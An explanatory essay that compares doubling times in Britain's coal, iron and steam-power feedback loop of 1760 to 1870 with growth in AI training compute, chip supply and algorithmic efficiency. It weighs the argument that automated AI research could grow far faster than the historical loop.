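# Why coal, steam and iron grew over decades, and whether AI-driven AI research can grow faster

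## The two feedback loops and what sets their speed

During the Industrial Revolution, roughly between 1760 and 1840, Britain's economy came to rely less on wood, muscle, wind and water and more and more on coal. Coal, steam engines and iron grew together, and each helped to produce the others. Artificial intelligence (AI) now shows a similar pattern, as the companies that build AI models use them to write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train the next ones. British coal output took decades to double and iron output roughly ten years or more, while the computing power used to train leading AI models doubles in months.

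Both are *feedback loops*, processes whose output becomes an input to their next round. Such loops are common. Lathes cut the parts of better lathes, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably have some feedback of this kind. So we can infer very little about how fast something grows from the existence of a loop, because the speed depends on how each link in the loop works.

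### Coal, engines and iron

Before coal, economic growth tended to limit itself. Wrigley (2003) explains in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that almost all fuel, fodder and raw material came from the land, and land under timber could not also grow food. An iron industry that burned more charcoal therefore left less land to feed its workers. Wrigley calls this negative feedback, because each step of expansion made the next one harder. Coal came from underground and took up little surface land, which made positive feedback possible, where each step makes the next one easier.

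The loop began with flooded mines. By the 1740s miners in north-east England had largely worked out the shallow seams, and deeper shafts flooded. British mines had failed to copy the drainage methods used in Germany and Liège, and according to the Economic History Society's *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, that failure pushed Britain towards the steam engine instead. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 burned coal to make steam, condensed the steam beneath a piston, and let atmospheric pressure drive the piston down to work a pump. It wasted most of its fuel, but this hardly mattered at a pithead because, as The Roots of Progress points out, the engine could burn the mine's own coal, apparently small pieces with little other use, so it didn't need a railway to bring fuel. Once a mine was drained, miners could dig deeper and raise more coal, some of which kept the engine running.

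Iron was harder to bring into the loop. Furnaces had always burned charcoal, and raw coal passed chemical impurities into the metal. An article on VoxEU describes many decades of trial and error before coal or coke could replace charcoal. Coke is coal that has been baked to drive off impurities, and Abraham Darby smelted iron with it at Coalbrookdale, in Shropshire, in 1709. A blast furnace also needs a strong stream of air. This came from bellows driven by waterwheels, so a dry summer could stop the furnace. Ironmasters therefore bought steam engines to pump the water back above the wheel for reuse. The Coalbrookdale Company installed one, named *Resolution*, in 1781–82. Later blowing engines drove the air pumps directly, without a wheel, so coal both fuelled the furnace and powered its blast.

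The iron then went back to the mines and the engine builders. Coalbrookdale cast cylinders in iron for Newcomen engines, which had previously needed expensive brass ones. Iron was also used for pump pipes, and mine owners fixed it over the wooden rails on which their wagons ran, long before steam locomotives appeared on the same lines. *Spread of the cycles*, a study of feedbacks in human history, includes transport in the loop because mines and factories needed a network to move heavy minerals, and that network opened up more deposits and wider markets, which attracted more investment. The railways also depended on coal. Wrigley, in *The Path to Sustained Growth*, stresses that they needed iron and steel on a large scale and much more energy than the old economy could supply.

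The economist William Stanley Jevons described most of this in *The Coal Question* (1865), calling coal all powerful "as the source especially of steam and iron". He also argued that more efficient engines strengthened the loop. Each improvement "does but accelerate anew the consumption of coal" (quoted in Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency*), because cheaper steam power made it worth opening works that would have lost money with the older engines. In a passage reproduced by the energy blog MasterResource, Jevons gave the example of Scottish ironmasters, who cut the coal they burned per ton of iron to less than a third, and total coal consumption rose tenfold. He added that cheap iron sped up other industries that burned coal.

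### The software loop and the hardware loop

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which chips carry out an immense number of arithmetic operations (the model's *training compute*) to fit the model to data. Developers can improve the result by using more or better chips, or by getting more out of the chips they have. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures the second kind of progress. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a new method reaches the same level with half the compute.

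The *software loop* runs on a fixed stock of chips. AI systems suggest changes to the training method, write the code, prepare data and run trials. The changes that work raise algorithmic efficiency, and the developer uses them to train a new model or improve an existing one, which then helps with the next round of research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this as the growth of a workforce. Better models amount to more, faster and more skilled researchers, who then produce even better models.

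People still do some of the work in this loop, but their share is shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

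In the *hardware loop*, AI helps produce better or more chips and data centres, which are then used to produce better AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides this loop in two, which matters because designing a chip and building a chip factory are very different jobs. In the *chip technology loop*, AI takes over research and design at companies like NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. The same number of factories then produces more capable chips. In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots increase the number of chips by mining the materials and by building and operating the factories (known as fabs).

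Money is another route to more chips, and it doesn't require robots or AI that designs chips. Better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which are used to train better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening inside AI firms, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Of the modern loops, the revenue loop is the most similar to the older one, in which profits from coal and iron paid for new mines and furnaces.

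### Lag, gain and doubling time

Two quantities set the speed of any such loop. The *lag* is the time between producing an output and using it as an input to the next round. The *gain* is the factor by which one round multiplies the output. If a coalfield raises 100 tons in one round, and the engines and iron made possible by that coal help it raise 125 tons in the next, the gain is 1.25. The *doubling time* is how long the output takes to double at its current rate of growth.

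The formula that joins them takes one step to derive. After *n* rounds, output has grown by the gain multiplied by itself *n* times. It has doubled when that product reaches 2, which happens after ln 2 / ln(gain) rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each round lasts one lag, so:

**doubling time = lag × ln 2 / ln(gain)**

With a gain of 1.25, doubling takes about 3.1 rounds, which is about 15.5 years if the lag is five years and about nine months if it is three months. The shorter lag makes the loop twenty times faster, even though each round achieves the same amount. To match that speed with a five-year lag, the loop would need a gain of about 87.

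| Gain per round | Doubling time with a five-year lag | Doubling time with a one-year lag | Doubling time with a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 175 years | 35 years | 8.8 years |
| 1.25 | 15.5 years | 3.1 years | 9 months |
| 2 | 5 years | 1 year | 3 months |

A loop with a short lag can still grow slowly. A loop that takes three months but adds only 2 per cent to output each round takes longer to double output than a five-year loop that doubles it every round. A loop can be slow because its lag is long, because its gain is small, or both, and we can't tell which from a measured doubling time alone. If the gain is 1, output stays level, and if it is below 1, output shrinks.

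Epidemiologists use the same relation. Their gain is the number of people or birds that each case infects, and their lag is the time from one infection to the next. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* describes the relation for two mosquito-borne viruses. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies an equivalent formula to AI and calls the lag the "generation time". Ord wants researchers to track it separately, because doubling time combines gain and lag into one number. For example, a loop that doubles its output in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two seconds. The formula describes a loop at one moment, so if the gain or the lag changes from round to round, the doubling time changes too.

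According to Forethought, the main lag in AI's software loop is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improvements to an existing model, such as fine-tuning it on extra data, take much less time. The lags are longer for chip technology. A factory can often start printing a new NVIDIA design immediately, but printing a useful stock of the new chips takes many months. An advance at ASML has no effect until the company has built the new machine and a fab has installed it, and new fabs take years to build. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) makes the same contrast between software and robots. A developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as training ends, while the inventor of a perfect humanoid robot would need years to manufacture millions of them.

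Any single figure for a loop's lag is therefore a simplification. Ord says the lags in AI range from seconds, for changes to the software scaffold around a model, to decades, for a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips. It is debatable which of these lags matter most. Forethought expects most of the progress to come from the fast parts, which would then help shorten the slow ones. Ord thinks the very fastest loops affect only a tiny fraction of what makes AI better at research, and would soon stop producing gains if nothing else improved.

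### The argument for escape

The difference in lags suggests that AI research could escape the pace of the older loop. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The older loop was slow because each round needed new physical capital, new transport and newly trained hands.
2. The software loop needs none of these anew in each round.
3. No other limit takes their place.

Therefore the software loop can run in months.

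The first two premises are mostly about lag. The third must also cover gain, because a loop with a three-month lag can still take years to double.

Chan and 21 co-authors, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, make a similar argument. A developer can use an improved AI system in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction that take years. They conclude that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Forethought also thinks the software loop has the shortest lag and the greatest potential for sudden change. Neither work bases its argument on coal and iron, so the historical comparison adds the first premise. Both accept the third premise with reservations. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at only about 50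 per cent, even after setting aside human obstacles such as regulation.

Each premise has critics. One objection to the first is that the coal, steam and iron loop may have been slow because it was weak. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate that steam engines used only a tenth of England's coal output by 1800. The decades of failed attempts to smelt iron with coal also suggest a cause that the premise leaves out, which is that it took a long time to find out what worked.

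The second premise depends heavily on the word "anew". The software loop does use physical capital, but it runs on existing chips and avoids the older loop's delays only while there are enough of them. Researchers need chips for experiments as well as for training, and Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a shortage would hold the loop back.

The same authors list further obstacles that bear on the third premise. Discoveries get harder to find as the easy ones run out, some tasks may resist automation, data may run short, and long training runs take time no matter how capable the researchers are. They think the loop could overcome all of these, but they call their evidence preliminary. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop is currently too weak for AI progress to keep speeding up without additional people or chips, though they also find that it has been getting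 stronger.

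## Doubling times of coal, iron and engine efficiency

Nobody in Georgian Britain recorded the lag or gain of the coal, steam and iron loop, but we can work out doubling times for coal and iron from historians' estimates of how much the country produced. Two estimates of either material at different dates are enough to use the earlier formula, with the years between them in place of the lag and the growth factor between them in place of the gain.

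An industry that grows by the same percentage every year has a constant doubling time, so growth speeds up only if the doubling time gets shorter. Rising tonnage isn't enough to show this, because an industry can add more tons each year than the year before while its percentage growth falls.

### Coal

Most modern figures for coal come from John Hatcher, Michael Flinn and Roy Church, who wrote successive volumes of a history of the British coal industry. Wrigley (2010) compiles their estimates in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*. England, Wales and Scotland together produced about 227,000 tons a year in the 1560s, 2.64 million in 1700–09, 5.23 million in the 1750s, 15.05 million in 1800–09 and 74.05 million in the 1850s.

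Coal output grew from 5.23 to 15.05 million tons in the second half of the eighteenth century, a factor of 2.88. The doubling time was therefore 50 × ln 2 / ln 2.88 = 50 × 0.693 / 1.057, or about 33 years. The same calculation gives 51 years for the first half of that century and 22 years for the first half of the nineteenth. Coal growth therefore sped up, with the doubling time falling by about a third from each half-century to the next.

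Long averages are misleading because the doubling time of coal output changed. According to *Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842*, output rose 137-fold between the 1560s and 1831, when it reached 31.5 million tons. That is an average doubling time of about 38 years, but the doubling time was about 40 years before 1700, 51 years in the early eighteenth century and about 30 years between 1800 and 1831. For the Industrial Revolution, a better single figure is 26 years, calculated from Wrigley's numbers for the 1750s to the 1850s.

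The estimates at both ends of the series are uncertain. For 1700, World History Encyclopedia's *Coal Mining in the British Industrial Revolution* gives 2.5 to 3 million tons. The doubling time over the next fifty years would be 47 years using the lower figure and 62 using the higher.

Two series for coal production overlap in the 1850s but differ. *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, an annual series in the American economic database FRED, starts at 64.7 million tons in 1854 and averages about 66 million for the rest of the decade. Church's figure is about 12 per cent higher. It covers a whole decade, while the earlier figures are for single years, so the interval between them may be nearer 55 years than 50. The doubling time for the first half of the nineteenth century is between 22 and 26 years, depending on the figure and interval used.

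In the annual series, output rose from 64.7 million tons in 1854 to 110.4 million in 1870, doubling about every 21 years. Starting from Church's figure instead and ending with the same 110.4 million gives a doubling time of about 26 years, which could make it seem that growth had slowed when only the source had changed. Growth held steady or sped up slightly until 1870, then slowed to a doubling every 31 years between 1870 and 1913.

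National totals also combine coalfields that grew at very different rates. Welsh output rose from 220,000 tons in the 1750s to 1.85 million in 1800–09, doubling every 16 years, while English output took 36 years to double. Even when British coal output was growing slowly in its early period, it grew faster than the supply of firewood, the fuel it replaced. Campop (2025), a Cambridge research group on population history, estimates that the firewood supply grew by about 0.1 per cent a year up to the middle of the eighteenth century, a rate at which it would have taken almost 700 years to double.

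### Iron

Iron statistics mainly count either *pig iron*, the crude metal that runs out of a blast furnace, or *bar iron*, which is pig iron that a forge has refined until a smith can work it. Much of the metal appears in both counts, so adding them together would count it twice.

Britain produced about 28,000 tonnes of pig iron a year in the 1750s, 180,000 in 1800 and 2.5 million in 1850, according to estimates that the historian Philip Riden published in 1977 and the Economics Observatory uses. Output grew by a factor of 13.9 between 1800 and 1850, so it doubled about every 13 years (50 × ln 2 / ln 13.9). From the mid-1750s to 1800, it doubled about every 17 years.

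The same article gives only 2,500 tonnes a year for the 1700s, which is almost certainly a mistake. That figure would mean that pig iron output doubled every 14 years in the early eighteenth century, nearly as fast as in the age of railways. King, in *The Production of the Iron Industry*, a chapter of a thesis on the English iron trade, finds that furnaces in England and Wales produced a fairly steady 16,000 tons or so of charcoal pig iron a year from about 1675 to 1715. Even that figure excludes the Weald, the old ironmaking district of south-east England. From 16,000 tons, output took about 60 years to double.

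Historians disagree about how to estimate pig iron output before the 1790s. Riden and others counted the blast furnaces and multiplied by an average yearly output. King doubts that a typical furnace existed. One might run for 25 weeks, another for more than a year before its lining wore out, and some then stood idle for years. Forges worked more steadily, so King estimated the output of about 290 of them year by year and calculated how much pig iron they must have used. For 1758 to 1782, counting furnaces gives almost 24,000 tons of charcoal pig iron a year, about 6,000 more than King's method gives.

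King traces that gap to one source, a list of ironworks for 1788, whose high furnace outputs had influenced the estimates for other years. The date matters because the industry's fastest growth is usually said to start in 1788. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, reports that pig iron output in 1796 was nearly double its 1788 level. In King's figures, output of coke pig iron alone slightly more than doubled, from 48,200 tons in 1788 to 101,000 in 1796. It then reached 223,000 tons in 1805 and 337,500 in 1811. The doubling time was therefore about 7.5 years from 1788 to 1796, 8 years from 1796 to 1805, and 10 years from 1805 to 1811.

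The year 1788 is an unreliable starting point for measuring growth in total pig iron output. Charcoal furnaces produced unusually large amounts that year, which makes later growth look too slow. They averaged over 590 tons each, up from about 400 a few years earlier, probably because forges had rapidly taken up a new coal-fired refining process and suddenly needed more pig iron. The number of furnaces had hardly begun to grow in response. King also suspects that the compiler of the 1788 list underestimated the output of coke furnaces or missed some of them, which would make later growth look too fast.

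An error of this kind changes the doubling time far more over eight years than over fifty. If coke furnaces produced 10 per cent more in 1788 than the list shows, the doubling time to 1796 rises from 7.5 years to 8.6. The same error in the figure for 1800 would raise the doubling time to 1850 only from 13.2 years to 13.7. So the near-doubling of the 1790s was real, but the exact doubling time is uncertain.

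Bar iron shows even more clearly how much the doubling time depends on the starting year. According to King, output in England and Wales reached about 22,000 tons around 1770, fell during the American War of Independence, and did not pass its 1770 level until 1784. It then grew by 6.6 per cent a year for two decades, to about 3.6 times its 1784 level. Output doubled every 11 years when measured from 1784, but every 18 years when measured from 1770 to the same end year.

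Growth figures for a new process can also overstate the growth of the industry. Bar iron from the new coal-based processes grew by 19 per cent a year between 1775 and 1800, doubling every four years. King calls this rate astounding, but some of that iron replaced metal that forges would otherwise have refined with charcoal, and total output grew much more slowly. Likewise, at their peak in the 1790s, coke pig iron grew by 9.8 per cent a year and all pig iron by 8.1 per cent, with doubling times of about 7.5 and 9 years.

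Iron did not keep up that pace. King finds that output declined slowly after 1811 and dropped sharply in 1816, after the Napoleonic Wars ended. From the 1811 peak to 1850 it doubled about every 14 years. This overstates the growth, because the 1850 figure counts all British pig iron and the 1811 figure counts only iron from coke furnaces. Coal growth sped up gradually over a century and a half, while iron growth sped up abruptly in the 1780s and 1790s and then slowed, though it remained faster than coal's.

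### Steam horsepower

Coal and iron output is a poor measure of how much steam power Britain had. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) relies on a count of stationary engines by the historian J. W. Kanefsky. By this count, Britain had 5,000 horsepower of installed steam power in 1760, 35,000 in 1800, 160,000 in 1830 and 2.06 million in 1870. The evidence is thin between 1800, when James Watt's patent expired, and the first factory returns of 1838, but Crafts accepts the general picture as accurate.

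Steam power doubled about every 14 years up to 1830 and every 11 years from 1830 to 1870. The 1870 count includes idle engines. Crafts uses a lower figure of 1.67 million horsepower for engines in use, which lengthens the second doubling time to about 12 years. The growth rate was therefore nearly steady, rising modestly after 1830.

These are short doubling times for the period, partly because steam started from almost nothing. In 1760 waterwheels supplied 70,000 horsepower, 14 times as much as steam, and steam did not match water until 1830. Britain's total power supply from steam, water and wind took 40 years to double after 1760. Its doubling time fell to 29 years between 1800 and 1830, and to 15 years between 1830 and 1870, when steam had become most of the total.

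### Duty and the efficiency of engines

Engineers judged a pumping engine by its *duty*, the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot by burning one bushel of coal. An engine with a duty of 5 million could raise 50,000 pounds of water a hundred feet on one bushel. Watt introduced the measure, and later writers calculated the duty of older engines from surviving test data. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (Pole, 1844) collected many of the early results. From 1811, Cornish mine owners paid for monthly reports on their engines. The engineer Joel Lean compiled these reports, which also spread know-how between mines.

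| Year | Engines | Average duty (millions) | Best engine (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | 15 Newcomen engines, Newcastle | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 1778 | 2 Newcomen engines, Cornwall | 7.0 | – |
| 1793 | 17 Watt engines, Cornwall | 19.6 | – |
| 1798 | 21 Watt engines, Cornwall | 15.8 | 27.5 |
| 1813 | 29 engines in Lean's reports, Cornwall | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| 1825 | 56 engines in Lean's reports, Cornwall | 32.0 | 45.4 |
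| 1835 | 51 engines in Lean's reports, Cornwall | 47.8 | 91.7 |
| 1838 | 61 engines in Lean's reports, Cornwall | 48.7 | 84.2 |

John Smeaton's engines came between Newcomen's and Watt's. Smeaton tested the 15 engines at Newcastle, then kept Newcomen's design but improved the proportions of its parts, which by Pole's account raised duty by nearly 50 per cent. His 1772 engine at Long Benton colliery reached a duty of 9.45 million. Gains at a single site could be larger if the old engine was poor. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, records a Smeaton engine with a duty of 9.1 million replacing one with a duty of only 4.6 million.

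Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, condensed the steam outside the cylinder, so the engine no longer wasted fuel by heating and cooling the cylinder at every stroke. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, puts the duty of Watt's pumping engines at 18 million at first and 26 million once the design matured. The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners according to how much coal their engines saved compared with the two old engines of 1778 in the table. Pole points out that this standard left out Smeaton's improvements, and mine owners later complained about it. The average duty in 1793 was nearly three times that of the old engines. Smeaton himself estimated that Watt's engines did about twice the duty of the improved Newcomen type.

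Progress then stopped for about twenty years. The average for 1798 was almost a fifth lower than for 1793, although both figures are uncertain. No authenticated report supports the 1793 figure, and a committee collected the 1798 figure to settle a dispute over the engines' performance. The committee's list, which Pole reproduces, ranges from 6.1 million for one small engine to 27.5 million for the engine at Herland mine, even without two results that seemed too high. Watt inspected the Herland engine and declared that no further improvement could be expected. By 1817 the best Cornish engine had a duty of 41.6 million.

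Average duty in Lean's reports rose 2.5-fold between 1813 and 1835, doubling about every 17 years. The best engine's duty rose 3.5-fold, doubling every 12 years. But the best engine of 1813 was no better than the one at Herland fifteen years earlier, and measured from 1798 the doubling time is 21 years. After 1834 the average barely changed. Engine efficiency improved in bursts, with a jump in the 1770s and 1780s, a pause, another long rise and then a plateau.

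Not all of the rise came from better designs. A Boulton and Watt engine at the Stray Park mine had a duty of 16 million when Lean's reports began and 32 million three years later, with the same cylinder. The group of engines covered by the averages also changed, as the number in the reports roughly tripled between 1812 and 1838.

Some engineers at the time did not believe the Cornish figures. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* quotes Robert Armstrong, a defender of Lancashire practice, who called them "gross exaggerations". It also describes an 1838 article in which G. H. Palmer put the greatest possible duty at 44 million, which the Cornish average already exceeded. Palmer based his limit on the theory that heat was a fluid called caloric. Physicists gave up that theory around 1850, so his limit is no longer a reason to reject the reports. In *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the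 Expansion of the Engineering Industry*, Kitsikopoulos (2023) still regards the reports as a good source for measuring engine performance.

Duty figures are also hard to compare because the bushel is a measure of volume, and its weight varied with the coal and with local custom. Nuvolari's definition uses 84 pounds, but other accounts of Cornish engines use 94, which makes the same engine's duty 12 per cent higher. Some later reports gave duty per hundredweight of 112 pounds, which makes it a third higher than with the 84-pound bushel.

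Comparing engines from different regions causes larger errors. Newcastle's engines burned cheap coal at the pithead, while Cornwall had to bring its coal by sea from Wales, so Cornish engineers had much more reason to save fuel. A trend line from Newcastle in 1769 to Cornwall in 1838 therefore reflects regional differences as well as progress over time. Cornwall's later gains were not typical of Britain either. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, find that the high-pressure engine responsible for these gains did not spread widely to other regions, and that Lancashire in particular kept using Watt's low-pressure type.

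For Britain as a whole, coal burned per horsepower-hour is a better guide. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, or 1.98 million an hour, so the Newcastle average of 5.6 million foot-pounds per 84-pound bushel of coal is about 30 pounds per horsepower-hour. Crafts gives the same 30 pounds for early Newcomen engines, 12.5 for Watt's engine and 5 for the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. (Crafts's paper prints "per year", but only "per hour" fits the numbers.) *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* also gives 5 pounds for a typical ocean steamship of the 1860s. By these figures, efficiency improved sixfold between about 1769 and 1850, doubling roughly every 31 years. The average engine in Lean's reports for 1838 already burned less than 4 pounds.

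### The historical doubling times compared

The table below uses the estimates above and gives a range where two defensible figures lead to different results. Efficiency is the work done per unit of coal, so a fall in coal use per horsepower-hour to one sixth counts as a growth factor of 6.

| Quantity | Period | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal output | 1560s–1831 | 137 | 38 years |
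| Coal output | 1700–09 to 1750s | 2.0 | 47–62 years |
| Coal output | 1750s to 1800–09 | 2.9 | 33 years |
| Coal output | 1800–09 to 1850s | 4.3–4.9 | 22–26 years |
| Coal output | 1854–1870 | 1.7 | 21 years |
| Pig iron, all | about 1700 to 1750s | about 1.7 | about 60 years |
| Pig iron, all | 1750s–1800 | 6.4 | 17 years |
| Pig iron, coke only | 1788–1796 | 2.1 | 7.5 years |
| Pig iron, all | 1800–1850 | 13.9 | 13 years |
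| Bar iron, all processes | 1784–1804 | 3.6 | 11 years |
| Steam horsepower | 1760–1830 | 32 | 14 years |
| Steam horsepower | 1830–1870 | 10.4–12.9 | 11–12 years |
| Average duty, Cornwall | 1778–1793 | 2.8 | 10 years |
| Average duty, Cornwall | 1793–1813 | 1.0 | no growth |
| Average duty, Cornwall | 1813–1835 | 2.5 | 17 years |
| Best duty, Cornwall | 1798–1835 | 3.3 | 21 years |
| Engine efficiency, Britain generally | about 1769–1850 | 6 | about 31 years |

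## Doubling times of training compute, chips and algorithms

Records of AI growth are far better than records of Georgian coal, but they also have gaps. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. Most of the current figures come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. "Frontier" models here are those that used the most training compute when they were released, and growth of 5× a year means multiplying by five every year.

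| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | no dates given |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | since 2023 |

The doubling times follow from the same formula as those for coal and iron.

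### Training compute and the money behind it

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows by 4× to 6× a year (90 per cent interval), which means it doubles every 4.6 to 6 months. Individual models are a poor guide to this trend. According to Epoch AI's database, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, published in May 2020, used about 160 times as much training compute as GPT-2 had fifteen months earlier. Calculated from those two models alone, the doubling time would be two months.

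A developer can increase training compute by spending more money or by getting more computing for each dollar. If spending grows 3.5× a year and computing per dollar grows 1.49×, training compute should grow 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2× a year, close to the measured 5×. Doublings per year can be added together, so they show how much each part contributes. Spending doubles about 1.8 times a year and computing per dollar about 0.6 times, so roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute comes from extra spending and a quarter from better chips.

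The three trends cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck. The chip trend is also uneven. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. But NVIDIA's GB300, on sale from 2025, delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, which gives the same average of 1.49× a year.

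Dividing up the growth another way gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a training run has grown 1.69× a year, the length of the run 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. Faster chips therefore supplied about 27 per cent of the doublings. The rest came from using more chips and running them for longer, both of which cost money.

Longer training runs can't keep adding to the growth of training compute forever. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and that developers have economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit they would reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year, doubling every six and a half months.

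### Chips sold and chips in use

The computing power of chips sold each quarter grows more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs, and its growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 6× in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a surge in orders, and 2.5× a year since. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

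Higher spending contributes less to the chip trend than to the growth of the largest training runs. In the quarterly sales figures behind the chip trend, spending rose by about 62 per cent from 2024 to 2025, while performance per dollar rose by 91 per cent, so better chips accounted for more than half of that year's growth in the computing power sold.

Computing power also grows much faster than the number of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that in the leading AI supercomputers, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6× a year. Total performance therefore doubled every nine months, while the number of chips took about 18 months to double.

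Sales figures, like iron output, measure what is added each year or quarter. Installed steam horsepower measured the total in existence, and the equivalent for AI is the computing power of all the AI chips in the world. Epoch AI estimates that this tripled in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a slightly higher rate of 3.3× a year. At these rates, the total doubles every seven or eight months. The total can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge like that of 2023, but if sales keep growing 2.5× a year, its growth should slow towards that rate. Some of these chips are not yet running, because the largest data centres take about two years to build.

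### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Cornish engineers could measure duty on a single working engine, but researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from many models, because it depends on how much compute different methods need to reach the same capability. Estimates of how fast it improves range from about 1.3× to 60× a year.

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic progress is to fix a level of capability, usually a score on a standard test, and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it falls. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, warns that the trend line often runs through only a handful of models and can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in one month, which compounds to more than 200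 million-fold in a year.

Statistical models use more of the data. They assume a formula that links a model's performance to its compute and release date, and fit it to many models at once. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for language models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed for *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell by a factor of about 3 a year. This became the standard figure, but its 95 per cent interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5× to 64×. The formula also treats all developers as having equally good methods at any one time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

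Experiments avoid that assumption. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements gave less than 2× on their own. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7×, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9× more efficient than the old design, because the improvements partly overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for what they had not tested, mainly better data, brought the total to about 76×, or roughly 1.5× a year over eleven years. The 2024 paper's total for the same period was 22,000×.

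### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the size of their experiments. Some improvements save a larger share of compute as models grow, so an experiment on small models will underestimate their savings in large ones.

The main example is the change from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design of 2017 on which today's language models build. In both designs the error falls as compute rises, but it falls faster in the Transformer. Suppose that the part of the error that training can remove is *a* × C<sup>−α</sup> for the old design and *b* × C<sup>−β</sup> for the new one, where C is training compute. The gain is the factor by which the new design cuts the compute needed to match the old one. Setting the two errors equal gives:

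**gain = (a/b)<sup>1/β</sup> × C<sup>1 − α/β</sup>**

If α and β are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain grew. Their Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest error level, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

An algorithmic gain that increases with compute can keep growing without new inventions. With compute rising 4.1× a year, the advantage of a modern Transformer over the LSTM grows by an estimated 63 per cent a year. This implies that the gain is proportional to compute raised to a power of about 0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.2. Measured against an ordinary Transformer instead, the same sequence of models shows a constant twofold gain.

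At 2023 compute levels, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers produced an estimated 352× gain. A 2022 correction to how developers split compute between larger models and more data contributed another 3.7×, and everything else contributed 2.6×. These estimates multiply to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the same research as 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier.

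These frontier figures are far less certain than the small-scale ones. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Ho points out that the frontier figures are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also leave out *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

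Ho's own best guess is that training as a whole, including post-training, becomes about 10× more efficient each year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. Ho admits that this sounds too fast. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make the newer model's methods a million times more efficient, though the two designs are not very different. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. Some of that data comes from other models, as in *distillation*, where developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its larger model's capability with 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation makes training look more efficient than it would be for someone starting without one.

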